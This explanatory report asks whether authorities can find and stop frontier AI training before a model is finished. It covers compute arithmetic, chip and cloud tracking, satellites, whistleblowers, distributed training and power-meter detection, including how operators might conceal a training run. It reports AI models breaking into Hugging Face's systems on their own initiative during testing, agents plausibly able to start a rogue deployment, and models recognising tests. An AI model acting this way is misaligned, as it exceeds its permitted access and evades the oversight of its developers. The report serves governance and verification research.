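# Can authorities detect and stop a dangerous AI system before it is finished?

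## What does it mean to stop an AI system before it is finished?

Early intervention means stopping a dangerous AI system before it is finished. An authority would have to notice that somebody is building such a system and halt the work. If a system turns out to be dangerous once it is on the market, a government can order its withdrawal, fine the company behind it or prosecute the people who misuse it. The concern is with frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached, and with superintelligence, a still hypothetical AI system substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks. The authorities that might step in include regulators, police forces, prosecutors, intelligence agencies and technical inspectors.

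Whether they could succeed depends partly on what "incomplete" means, and the way developers make these models leaves that surprisingly unclear.

### How developers make a frontier model

To build an AI system, developers first buy or rent specialised chips and run them together in a data centre. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common AI chips in mid-2025, cost around $30,000, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which argues for a worldwide halt. Each chip draws about as much power as an average American home, so a site with hundreds of thousands of them needs as much electricity as a small city.

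Staff then collect and clean the training data, and pre-training begins. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, describes pre-training as exposing a model to billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio. When the model makes mistakes, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable computers can run the model. A training run is the continuous computation that adjusts the weights. For pre-training, it takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. During the run, the developer saves copies of the weights, known as checkpoints, so that it doesn't have to start over after a hardware failure.

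Pre-training produces a base model that has broad knowledge but follows instructions poorly. Post-training turns it into a capable assistant, or an agent that pursues goals with tools such as a web browser. Much of post-training is reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Developers alternate between post-training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. Some of the tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, check whether a model can do something seriously harmful, such as attack computer networks without help.

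The developer then combines the model with other software, such as filters and tools. Often the first users are the company's own staff, a stage called internal deployment. The developer may later release the model, either as a service that it can switch off or by publishing the weights, which nobody can recall.

### Why there is no finishing date

The stages overlap and repeat, and a model can be used long before the last stage. OpenAI's system card for its o1 model, a safety document from December 2024, describes giving outside testers snapshots of the model from different stages of training. The testers could question these snapshots and probe them for risks, as they would with a released product. An early snapshot is a poor model, but it works, and whoever holds it can continue training it.

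Internal deployment also makes it harder to say when a system is finished, because some employees can be using a model for real work while others are still developing it. Anthropic wrote that its Mythos model was "widely used internally during the later stages of its development" (quoted in Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*). *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on internal deployment, predicts that the most advanced future systems will all be used first inside the companies that develop them.

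The internal version may also be riskier. Kwon and Casper (2026) point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* that companies often do their own research with "helpful-only" versions, which comply with any request. An internal system may also have write access to experimental code and the ability to launch new training runs, neither of which an outside customer would get.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, on their own initiative during safety testing, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI later traced the activity to an internal research model whose reinforcement learning had begun in May or June. The company never intended to release this model, so a rule that applied only at release would not have covered it.

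Release doesn't clearly mark when a system is finished either. Developers keep fine-tuning models after launch, and capabilities accumulate over successive rounds without pre-training being repeated. Developers can also use distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a stronger one. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites researchers who did this with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation can't advance the frontier, since the stronger model must already exist, but it makes the first appearance of a capability matter more because later copies take few resources to make.

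An authority therefore has to decide which harm it wants to prevent. If it fears criminal misuse by the public, the deadline is release. If it fears theft, the deadline is when the weights become worth stealing, which may be well before the end of post-training. If it fears the model's own conduct, the deadline is when the model first gets tools and network access, possibly during training. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restrictions on training, post-training and inference (running a trained model to get answers or actions) as separate capacities. A government that can restrict only large training runs can do little about a dangerous model that already exists.

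### How much time a training run allows

The usual measure of a training run's size is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it uses. Lawmakers use FLOP to set compute thresholds, above which a legal duty or ban applies. A run's total FLOP also gives a rough idea of how long an authority has to stop it.

Take a data centre with 100,000 H100 chips, about $3 billion worth at the price above. One H100 performs at most about 990 trillion operations a second, or 9.9 × 10^14. Chips in a large run spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from one another, so suppose that they reach 40% of that peak. Each chip then performs 3.96 × 10^14 operations a second, and the whole site performs

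100,000 × 3.96 × 10^14 = 3.96 × 10^19 FLOP per second.

A day has 86,400 seconds, which gives about 3.42 × 10^24 FLOP per day. A training run of 10^26 FLOP therefore lasts

10^26 ÷ (3.42 × 10^24) ≈ 29 days.

That is the time available to an authority that learns of the run on its first day. If it learns on day 15, two weeks remain. The time also depends heavily on the number of chips and the size of the run. With twice as many chips, the run would finish in under 15 days, while a run five times as large on the original site would take nearly five months.

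Closing a training site may only delay the system if a copy of its latest checkpoint survives. By the end of day 20 the site has done about 68% of the work, and the latest checkpoint contains the result. Suppose the police close the building that evening but miss a copy of the weights, and the operator has another 20,000 chips elsewhere. At the same efficiency, the remaining computation would take about 46 days instead of the nine it needed at the original site, so the raid would delay completion by about five weeks.

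The 29 days also cover only one long run. If that run is pre-training, the developer still has to do post-training and testing, so an authority worried about the final product has longer to act. But the extra time may be harder to use, because post-training generally needs less computation than pre-training. Recent gains in capability have also come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation when the model is used, so a state that watches only for enormous runs could miss the stage at which a model becomes dangerous.

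### Five tasks

Now suppose the operator of the 100,000-chip site has told nobody about the training. This is undeclared training, meaning the operator has not reported it to an authority entitled to know. Before the state can stop the work, it has to find the site, recognise that the chips are training a model, judge that the model will be dangerous, and have the legal power to act.

Finding the site would fall mainly to intelligence agencies, with their satellites and informants, and to regulators who hold records of chip sales. Barnett and colleagues observe that an authority can't inspect or shut down hardware it can't locate. They rate the tracking of chip shipments and the periodic inspection of data centres as technologically ready. They give chips that report their own location through secure hardware the lowest of their three grades, which is for techniques that lack even functional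 prototypes. The grades cover only the technology, so a technique rated ready may still lack the legal authority or funding needed to use it.

A building full of AI chips does not prove that anyone is training a system there, because the same chips are also used to answer customers' questions and, in a few cases, to run weather simulations. An inspector would have to tell training from other work, perhaps by examining the machines or taking measurements on site. The state then needs specialists to judge the danger, either within a regulator or at a government testing body such as the UK's AI Security Institute. They would want to test a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the unfinished system, and getting one requires either the developer's cooperation or some means of compelling it.

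Authorities need legal power before they can stop an AI system. A regulator needs a statute that lets it demand information or forbid a run. Police and prosecutors need an offence to investigate, and usually a court's approval before they enter a building. Authorities may then stop the work by ordering the operator to halt, sending in police or cutting the power supply. They also have to account for every copy of the weights.

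The tasks depend on each other, so failure at one can waste success at the others. For example, Kwon and Casper note that a bill in the US Congress, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, would let regulators request code, data and model weights. But regulators would already have to know which companies to investigate, and a purely internal system gives them no signal. Kwon and Casper call the problem circular, since oversight depends on information that only oversight could compel. Conversely, an intelligence agency might locate a site through a secret source but have no evidence it is willing to show a judge.

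If each of the five tasks had an 80% chance of success, independently of the others, all five would succeed about 33% of the time. Even if every task succeeded, the work could take too long. Ten days to find the site and a week each for access, testing and a court order add up to 31 days, two more than the run lasts.

It is unrealistic, however, to assume that the tasks are independent. Nearly all of them are easier if the developer has registered its data centre and lets inspectors in, and harder if it is hiding. A single whistleblower might reveal a training run's location, its purpose and the developer's own worries about it. Authorities are therefore likely to have much better odds of stopping a declared project than a secret one.

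### Why act early, and why wait

The argument for acting before release is that withdrawing a model can't undo some harms. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, makes this argument in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), which criticises safety policies that centre on checks before public deployment. Such checks suit cars and toys, where the main risk falls on the customer. A powerful model can do harm without any customers, because thieves may steal the weights, employees may misuse the model in secret, or the model may pursue goals that nobody intended, perhaps while it is still in training. METR adds that training is harder to reverse than use. Taking a model offline ends the misuse that depended on access to it, but a company that stops training still has weights worth stealing. *Why we should regulate AI before development*, an older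 essay from the Centre for Future Generations, makes a similar case and cites the leak of the weights of Meta's LLaMA model as an example.

Regulators in some other industries already examine work before it reaches the public. US nuclear plants have government inspectors on site, and drug companies must submit trial protocols to the regulator before testing begins. These precedents are of limited use for AI, because nuclear and drug regulators have a much better idea of what to look for.

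One argument for waiting is that an authority that intervenes halfway through training is acting on a prediction about the finished model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while governments that wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. Tests before deployment don't reliably predict what a model will do in the world. They often overstate how useful a system is in practice, so a frightening result may be a false alarm. A reassuring result may also be wrong, because models have become more likely to recognise a test.

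AI systems already do useful work in medicine and science, and a halt would delay new ones. Barnett and colleagues, who want governments to be able to halt AI development, concede that their measures would greatly expand government authority over it. They argue that control after a dangerous model has spread would be even more invasive and might not be possible. Adevărul's *OpenAI oprește antrenarea celor mai noi modele* reports that Donald Trump considers the fears about AI exaggerated and said in September 2026 that the United States would not slow down because it meant to keep its lead over China.

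Some of the evidence that sceptics ask for now exists, at least for harm inside developers. The *International AI Safety Report*, which drew on material published before December 2025, judged that current systems lacked the capabilities to escape human control permanently. By mid-2026, after access to the best internal models at four companies, METR had concluded that agents there plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge (summarised in its *Progress Report*, 2026). The finding is tentative and concerns something much smaller than a permanent loss of control, but it places part of the risk before release. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes OpenAI as saying in August 2026 that, as models improve, "the risks associated with developing and testing them internally also grow".

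Much of the disagreement is about which mistake is easier to repair. A developer can resume an interrupted run from its last checkpoint. OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models after an incident in September 2026 and restarted on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Nobody can be as confident of recovering a stolen copy of the weights. This favours early action where theft or loss of control is a serious possibility, though less strongly than the OpenAI example suggests, because OpenAI chose when to stop and restart. Even so, it described the security work that followed the earlier Hugging Face breach as bringing "great cost and delays to frontier research". A company under a government order would choose neither date, and its rivals might keep training in the meantime.

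## Can authorities find training that nobody has declared?

To stop a secret training run, an authority first has to find it. Because the operator has reported nothing, investigators have to rely on other evidence, such as chip sales, electricity use, a large new building or a report from a worried employee. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) calls for evidence that is early enough to reveal a violation before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, and reliable enough that a violation would very probably be detected.

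Most researchers who study this problem focus on how one government could check whether another is keeping to a treaty, which is harder than a domestic investigation. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a violator will choose whichever route is least likely to be discovered. A system of checks is therefore only about as good as its weakest part, and a hidden data centre is an obvious way around inspections of the known ones.

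### How big a secret project would be

Frontier training is hard to hide mainly because it needs so much equipment. Colossus 2, a data centre project of Elon Musk's company xAI, is on the scale of 1,000 megawatts (MW). According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), satellite surveillance reliably reveals data centres above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. A 10 MW site has roughly the computing capacity of 10,000 H100 chips.

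At the same ratio, the 100,000-chip site from the earlier example would need about 100 MW. A smaller site is harder to find but takes longer to finish a given training run. The times below assume, as before, that the chips reach 40% of their peak speed.

| Size of site (H100-equivalents) | Approximate power | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | 7 hours | 29 days |
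| 10,000 | 10 MW | 3 days | 10 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | 10 months | 80 years |

Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, considers frontier-scale data centres impossible to hide because they use too much power and space. He cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training OpenAI's GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP, so 10^26 is a fair round number for a frontier run. A single site using less than 10 MW needs at least ten months to do that much computation. For a run a hundred times smaller, at 10^24 FLOP, 1,000 chips can finish in a month.

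The chance of finding secret training depends heavily on how much computing power a dangerous system needs. That amount is likely to fall as developers find more efficient methods. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that when it does, the search for hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail.

### Chip sales and supply-chain records

Chip sales are the best place to start looking, because so few companies can make the chips. TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory they use, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that nobody could currently make frontier chips in a secret factory, because it would be too large and complex. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than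 relying on finding covert data centres, because these may be difficult to detect and a developer may be able to make several of them work as one.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. To find undeclared chips, authorities might collect the last few years of sales records from chip designers such as Nvidia and Huawei and from server makers such as Dell, then compare them with the clusters that owners had declared. They would then look for any chips that were sold but not declared. A government can compel its own companies to hand over complete records, while foreign inspectors might see only a sample. The method could expose some classified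 programmes, because they have probably bought chips through traceable channels at some point.

A count by Epoch AI, which Koopmanschap and Barten report, is the best evidence of how much public records reveal. Of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million, or 78%, to the company that owned them. It attributed another 1.12 million to China. The remaining 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown owners. But Epoch AI could identify the buildings that housed the chips for only 15% of the total.

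A government could certainly do better than 15%, since Epoch AI looked only for large sites and relied on public sources. But the gap between 78% and 15% shows how much work remains after an investigator learns who owns a chip. The margin for error is also small, because if the chips were all H100-class, the 100,000 needed for the 29-day run would be about 0.5% of the world's stock.

A register of new chips could start at the factory. Baker and colleagues suggest checking the location and owner of random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction, using inspections, cameras and serial numbers that are hard to fake. Buyers of small quantities could be exempt. If every new chip went into such a system, authorities would have to search only once for hidden chips, among those sold before it began. That search would be difficult because there are already millions of these older chips.

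Chips might also report their own location. Servers at known places would send the chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within about 1,500 kilometres. The chip signs the reply with a secret key to prove that no other device is answering. Scher and Thiergart call this key the weak point, because anyone who extracts it can fake the chip's location. Barnett and colleagues gave the secure version of this technique their lowest grade for readiness.

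A cruder version could come sooner through an update to the chips' firmware, the basic software that controls them. Scher and colleagues suggest bundling location tracking with security fixes that owners want, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough to withstand a determined state. Owners could also refuse the update. For now, the dependable method is to send inspectors to count the chips at declared sites and install cameras to check that none leave. This requires no new technology, but it works only at sites the authority already knows about.

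### Customer records of cloud providers

A developer can also rent chips from a cloud provider. The provider knows who is paying, how many chips the customer has reserved and for how long, and a regulator could require it to report large orders. Governments could also require cloud companies to check who their customers are, as banks already must. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight detailed proposals for international AI agreements and found that only two would require these checks, although five would require some reporting of computing use.

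These records would be most useful against a customer whose explanation for its computing use is implausible. Baker and colleagues give the example of a major AI company that claims to be using $1 billion worth of computing for weather simulations. The records would also make the provider answerable for violations it fails to report. A cloud company should notice a violation on its own machines sooner than an outside inspector could, so failing to report one might suggest that it was complicit.

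But customer records don't cover developers who own their chips. They are also less useful if a customer splits its orders among several providers or rents through intermediaries, because no single provider then knows the full amount. And a provider in a country that wants the project to succeed may never pass on its records.

### Electricity, heat and satellite images

The electricity supply of a large AI site is hard to disguise. A site with hundreds of thousands of chips needs its own substation and large transmission lines, which analysts can see even in public satellite images. Scher and colleagues consider buried lines an unlikely solution, because digging the trenches would take a long time and be visible from above. Domestic authorities can more easily ask the grid operator which customers use unusual amounts of power.

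High electricity consumption alone is not enough to identify a data centre, because aluminium smelters and desalination plants use comparable amounts. Investigators would need to rule out these industrial sites. Scher and colleagues propose inspecting every aluminium smelter to make sure that nobody has secretly turned one into a data centre. That is feasible because smelters are few and large, but inspection becomes impractical as the search moves down to sites of 1 MW or less, where there are many more buildings. A site that generates its own electricity may not appear in the grid operator's figures, although the generating equipment takes up space and gives off heat.

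Satellite images help narrow the search. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, cooling equipment is the feature that best distinguishes data centres from other buildings, because nearly all the electricity that enters a chip leaves it as heat. Infrared images can show some of that heat directly. Intelligence agencies have the best satellites, but commercial images are good enough for much of this work. Epoch AI used them with building permits and company documents to confirm the details of the sites it studied.

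It is less certain how well the method would work on a site whose owner wants to hide it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compares images of two known data centres with the progress their owners had announced. The sites are xAI's original Colossus in Memphis and one in Ajman in the United Arab Emirates. This is a good way to learn what construction looks like, but the analysts already knew where to look. Cankaya (2024), in *Are you secretly training AI?*, argues that an operator might mask any one sign of a large site but would struggle to mask its power, heat and network connections together. The argument is plausible, but it comes from a theoretical course project and nobody has tested it in a realistic search.

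*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines an extreme case, a seabed site with 100,000 H100-equivalents. According to the study, such a site is technically feasible under demanding conditions and might escape detection completely once running. Infrared images would be of little use except in very shallow or calm water. But the builders would need fabrication yards and cable-laying ships, which satellites can monitor, and large training runs currently require a lot of hands-on maintenance. The study therefore concludes that other ways of evading a treaty would probably be much easier.

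On land, too, training may last only a month, but the operator also has to hide the site throughout its construction, which gives an authority much longer to notice it.

### Employees and contractors

Hundreds of people usually work on a frontier model, and any of them might reveal undeclared training. Baker and colleagues counted the contributors named in developers' papers and found 287 for OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 for Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 for Google DeepMind's Gemini. These lists probably leave out many others who would know something, such as the people who build and maintain the data centres.

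A rough calculation shows why the numbers matter. Suppose that each of 287 people has a 1% chance of reporting the project, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.99^287 ≈ 94%.

With 50 people, the chance that at least one reports drops to about 40%. With 287 people still, but only a 0.1% chance that each reports, it drops to about 25%. These figures also make the generous assumption that each person decides independently. An organisation that picks loyal staff and monitors them closely lowers everyone's chance of reporting at once. For this reason, Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear, though they rate them as cheap, familiar and ready to use.

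Authorities can make insiders more likely to report undeclared training. Baker and colleagues suggest anonymous channels, financial rewards, and regular in-person meetings between employees and inspectors, so that an employer can't keep the two apart. The MIRI draft would ban retaliation, cancel any confidentiality agreement that prevented reporting, and offer asylum to informants and their families. Scher and colleagues expect people to come forward because a treaty like theirs would exist only if concern about AI was already widespread. If they are right, a government acting today without such a treaty should expect fewer people to come forward.

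Inspectors can also interview staff and look for inconsistencies in their answers. How well this works depends on how well the staff can lie. Baker and colleagues note that better lie detectors would help but advise against developing them, because governments could abuse them.

A secret project might manage with fewer people than a commercial one. Scher and colleagues cite a 2025 interview with David Luan, then head of Amazon's research lab for artificial general intelligence, who said he would trust fewer than 150 people to develop a frontier model with a huge computing budget. If so few experts are essential, intelligence agencies can try to track where they work, and an unexplained disappearance from public research would be a clue. But a small team is also easier for the project to vet. AI systems are taking over more of the engineering too, which reduces the number of potential informants,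 although people will still have to build and repair the data centres for some time.

### Financial and signals intelligence

The chips in the example cost $3 billion, and a payment that large is difficult to explain away. Auditors can check whether an organisation's income and spending add up, and question the suppliers of the other specialised equipment a data centre needs. An operator may forge documents, but then more people have to take part in the deception. *aml for ai as a verification mechanism*, a post on the LessWrong forum, proposes adapting the methods that banks use against money laundering. It mentions that the writer's acquaintances in Ukraine built a tool to search the government's procurement website and estimate the country's computing capacity. Public contracts are a promising source where they exist, but a classified project's purchases would normally not appear in them.

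Intelligence agencies can intercept communications, which is called signals intelligence, and may also break into computers to read internal documents. Unlike an inspection, neither requires the target's consent. Writers on treaties have rather neglected both methods. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, two include financial intelligence and two include signals or cyber intelligence.

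The nuclear precedent suggests that national intelligence agencies deserve more attention. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, has often learned of violations from them rather than through its own work. Scher and colleagues cite two cases in which inspectors learned where to look from intelligence. Member states supplied satellite images and documents on Iran's undeclared uranium enrichment, and intelligence on North Korea's undeclared plutonium production led the IAEA to demand a special inspection.

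The main weakness is that other people have to trust the agency. It may be unwilling to reveal how it knows, and a third country cannot easily check the claim. Only a few states have intelligence services that can follow a secret AI project abroad, so the rest would depend on what those states chose to share.

### Smuggled chips and state-run sites

Smuggling makes sales records less reliable, and much of the search depends on those records. Scher and colleagues think that smugglers have brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. They cite no source, and the tenfold range shows how uncertain the estimate is. Baker and colleagues quote a forecast that Nvidia would ship 1.5 to 2 million H100s in 2024, so 1 million smuggled chips would equal at least half of that year's shipments.

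Even the lower figure would be enough for the 29-day run if a single organisation had all the chips, but they have presumably gone to many different buyers. Anyone who gathered 100,000 of them in one place would also need 100 MW of electricity and a very large building, which satellites could reveal even if nobody had recorded the sale. Authorities therefore have good reason to combine methods that fail in different ways. Domestic police can also help by posing as buyers or sellers of chips and by watching the repair trade.

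A state-run project is harder to expose. A government can order its grid operator, customs service and chip companies to say nothing. It can also put the site inside a military facility, and Scher and colleagues accept that foreign intelligence may be unable to get inside. Whistleblowers there face prison or worse. If the country also makes its own AI chips, foreign sales records help little. Other governments are left mainly with satellite imagery, intercepted communications and the occasional defector.

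*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) concludes that, with a serious effort, states could within a few years verify each other's compliance with rules on AI in data centres. But the scheme it describes requires governments to allow special monitoring hardware in their data centres and to build a shared facility that both sides trust. It would be much more useful for checking what happens at known sites than for finding unknown ones.

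Published figures set only loose limits on how much computing a government could hide. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that between hundreds of thousands and millions of chips have no known owner. That is an upper limit on how many such chips secret projects might hold, and most of them probably belong to ordinary businesses that nobody has tried to trace. A state could also divert chips whose owners are on record, which the estimate would miss.

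The MIRI draft gives the most specific figures on how long clusters could stay hidden. It would have authorities register every cluster above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day of the treaty, those above 1,000 by day 10, those above 100 by day 100, and all others covered by the treaty within two years. The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP, and the deadlines roughly match the time a cluster of each size would need to reach that limit if its chips ran at full theoretical speed. That time is about 12 days for 1,000 chips and about 117 days for 100 chips.

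These are targets, not forecasts, and they assume that governments have prepared by tracking chips before the treaty begins. They are also too slow for the largest sites, because a hidden cluster of 100,000 chips could pass the limit in under three hours. The authorities would have to know about such a cluster in advance.

### Training spread over many small sites

So far the project has needed one large site. Developers prefer a single site because chips training the same model have to exchange enormous amounts of data. Each group of chips works through part of the training data and calculates how the weights should change. The groups then have to combine their results. Connections inside a modern data centre carry 400 gigabits a second or more.

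Newer methods reduce the traffic between sites. In DiLoCo methods, short for distributed low-communication training, each site trains its own copy of the model independently for a number of steps. The sites then exchange compressed summaries of what changed, average the results and continue training. In theory, this can work over an ordinary internet connection of less than 100 megabits a second. Researchers at Google and elsewhere developed these methods for legitimate reasons, but the methods would also let a developer divide a project among buildings too small to attract attention.

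Splitting training across sites makes it less efficient. The copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of what each has learned. This loss grows with the number of sites. A small site also has too little memory for a very large model, so the developer may have to train a smaller one for longer than is efficient.

MIRI's draft treaty requires owners to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (April 2026), a MIRI blog post summarising a then unpublished report, examined whether distributed training could defeat this rule. The study's simulator extrapolates from the efficiency of distributed training in published experiments to larger networks that nobody has tried. It indicated that a developer could train a large model on many clusters that each fell below the registration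 limit. The draft already prohibited linking clusters in this way, but an inspector who found one small cluster would struggle to prove that it belonged to a network.

In response, MIRI changed the definition of a cluster that owners must register. The old definition considered only computing speed, but the new one also includes any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. Some chips have a lot of memory for their speed, so under the old definition a cluster could be slow enough to avoid registration and still hold a large model. MIRI says the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and forces the developer to use five times as many sites.

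The post gave readers no way to check those two figures. Rahman's paper, which followed in May, explains the model and comes with a public simulator. It estimates that under the original definition a developer would have needed about $1.6 million of hardware to exceed 10^24 FLOP, $31 million to exceed 10^25 and $3.8 billion to exceed 10^26. The first two sums are low enough that many companies could afford them.

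At the frontier, by contrast, the network that reaches 10^26 FLOP in Rahman's model has about 4,700 sites and wastes nearly four-fifths of its computation. The AI it trains would be only as good as one trained efficiently at a single site with about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. If MIRI's fivefold increase applies here, the developer would need around 23,500 sites, which fits the post's reference to "tens of thousands".

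The extra sites are probably a bigger obstacle than the extra cost. A government that can spend $3.8 billion on a secret programme can probably spend twice that, but every additional site needs premises, electricity and visits from technicians. For this reason, MIRI calls it highly unlikely that such a network could remain secret. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblowers and chip tracking to remain useful when training is dispersed, even though satellite images and inspections become much less effective. Rahman adds forensic accounting to these methods.

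The simulator may underestimate what a developer could achieve. Rahman had to revise one of its assumptions after a real distributed project, Covenant-72B, compressed its data far more than he had allowed for. A more serious reservation is that MIRI's conclusion depends on a treaty requiring even very small clusters to be registered. Without one, a developer would not have to limit each site to 16 chips. Scher and Thiergart are concerned about groups of data centres with perhaps 5,000 chips each. By the ratio used above, such a site needs about 5 MW, half the level at which satellites can reliably detect it, and a few dozen of them would have more raw capacity than the 100,000-chip site. Such a group seems a more realistic danger than tens of thousands of tiny sites.

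### Which projects would probably be found

A private company that built a frontier-scale site in a country with a functioning regulator would almost certainly fail to keep it secret. The chip seller, the electricity supplier and the construction workers would all know. Epoch AI has located many such sites using only public sources. The company might still hide what it was doing there, because a site that openly serves customers can also train a model.

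The United States or China would probably notice another government's large site while it was being built. Proving what the site was for would be harder, and the training might well be over before anyone could do so. Detection would be much less certain if a state used chips that appeared in no foreign sales record and divided them among medium-sized sites. The authorities would then depend heavily on spies and defectors, and nobody can estimate well in advance how likely they are to succeed.

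Small projects are the most likely to escape detection. They can't match the most advanced models by training from scratch, but somebody who has stolen an advanced model's weights can skip pre-training. The MIRI draft sets a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP for further training of an existing model. A hundred H100s could reach that in about a month while drawing roughly 0.1 MW, in a building that looks ordinary from above. Unless there was a record of the chips' sale, the authorities would probably need a tip from somebody involved.

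## Can an inspector tell whether known chips are training a model?

Once the authorities have found a data centre, or its owner has registered it, they still have to find out what its chips are doing. The operator may say it uses the chips only to answer customers' questions.

An inspector can use workload classification, which means inferring from power draw or other physical readings whether chips are training a model, running one or doing something else. For a more thorough check, the inspector can make the operator declare every job, then repeat some of the work to see whether the declarations are true. Classification takes fewer resources and reveals fewer secrets, but it gives only a probability.

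### Why training has a rhythm

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of examples through the model, calculate changes to the weights and exchange their results. They draw more power while calculating than while waiting for the exchange. In a large run this cycle repeats about once a second, and because thousands of chips go through it together, the whole site's power draw rises and falls with it. Published measurements suggest that the draw falls by about 30% during each exchange.

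During inference, power draw fluctuates without a regular rhythm because requests arrive at unpredictable times and the software adds them to the batch and removes them at every step.

Training on a text also takes more energy than just processing it, because the chips must also calculate changes to the model's weights. That calculation requires about twice as many operations as running the text through the model, so training takes about three times as much computation in total. An operator can spread out or reduce the extra work, but can't train the model without some of it.

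### Detecting the rhythm at the electricity supply

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines whether an inspector could find this pulse with a single meter on a data centre's power supply. The inspector would own the meter, so the operator couldn't falsify its readings through software.

The main technical difficulty is that the rhythm drifts. Every step waits for the slowest chip, and overheating or a congested network connection can slow the whole run for hours. The detector therefore has to follow a moving frequency. It divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly the power varies at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

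score = (total contrast along the path − number of frequency steps moved) ÷ 36

The contrast is the logarithm of the signal's strength at the chosen frequency relative to that frame's median. The path can shift to follow a drifting rhythm, but it loses a point for each step, so it can't simply jump to the strongest frequency in every frame. In one simulated example, inference scored 0.73, below the alarm threshold of about 0.91.

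This tracker detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them. Its false-alarm rate, the share of innocent cases it wrongly flagged, was 1% for each five-minute window. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was steady but only 23% when it drifted substantially.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. When the simulated meter took only one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. Ordinary billing meters are far too slow, but a suitable meter is modest equipment that inspectors could add to an existing site.

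### Operators who try to hide

An operator who knows about the meter can try to hide the rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues tested eight kinds of concealment at a total of 46 settings, and the tracker still detected at least 95% of training at 43 of them. But the strongest concealment they found hid training in 73% of five-minute windows.

A frontier training run lasts much longer than five minutes, so the inspector can combine weak evidence from many windows. The method starts with a total of 1 and multiplies it after each window. The multiplier is 5 for a window that looks more like training than 99% of innocent ones, and about 0.7 for a typical innocent window. The alarm sounds when the total passes 1,000, as it would if the first five windows all had a multiplier of 5. If the windows are independent, the chance that an innocent site ever reaches 1,000 is at most 0.1%, however long the inspector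 watches.

With this method, the tracker caught 44% of the best-hidden runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day. Watching for longer would probably add little, because the evidence did not build up over time for 25 of the 200 simulated runs, so the method would be unlikely ever to flag them.

Concealment also makes training less efficient. Kimpson and colleagues measured this effect by training a small language model with 30 million weights. The form of concealment that was hardest to detect required 93% more computation to reach the same result, or 81% more after they tuned the settings. Another form required 267% more, and the tracker took no more than six hours to detect each simulated run that used it.

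If the 93% penalty applied to the 29-day run in the earlier example, the run would take about 56 days, giving the authorities almost four more weeks. But frontier models are thousands of times larger than the one in this experiment, and nobody has shown that the penalty is the same for them.

### Innocent work that looks like training

Some work other than training has a similar rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues simulated several such loads, including a non-AI calculation with a regular cycle, an oscillating power controller and inference requests that arrive at fixed intervals. They tested classifiers more elaborate than the tracker, and every classifier mistook every load for training in at least 97% of cases. Real data centres may well run work like this, for example when a company processes many documents overnight.

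Inspectors could keep a list of known sources of false alarms at each site. They would need access to the equipment to compile it, and they would have to hide it from the operator. A site may also be allowed to do small amounts of training, and inspectors can't easily tell from the meter whether a rhythm comes from a permitted run or a much larger one.

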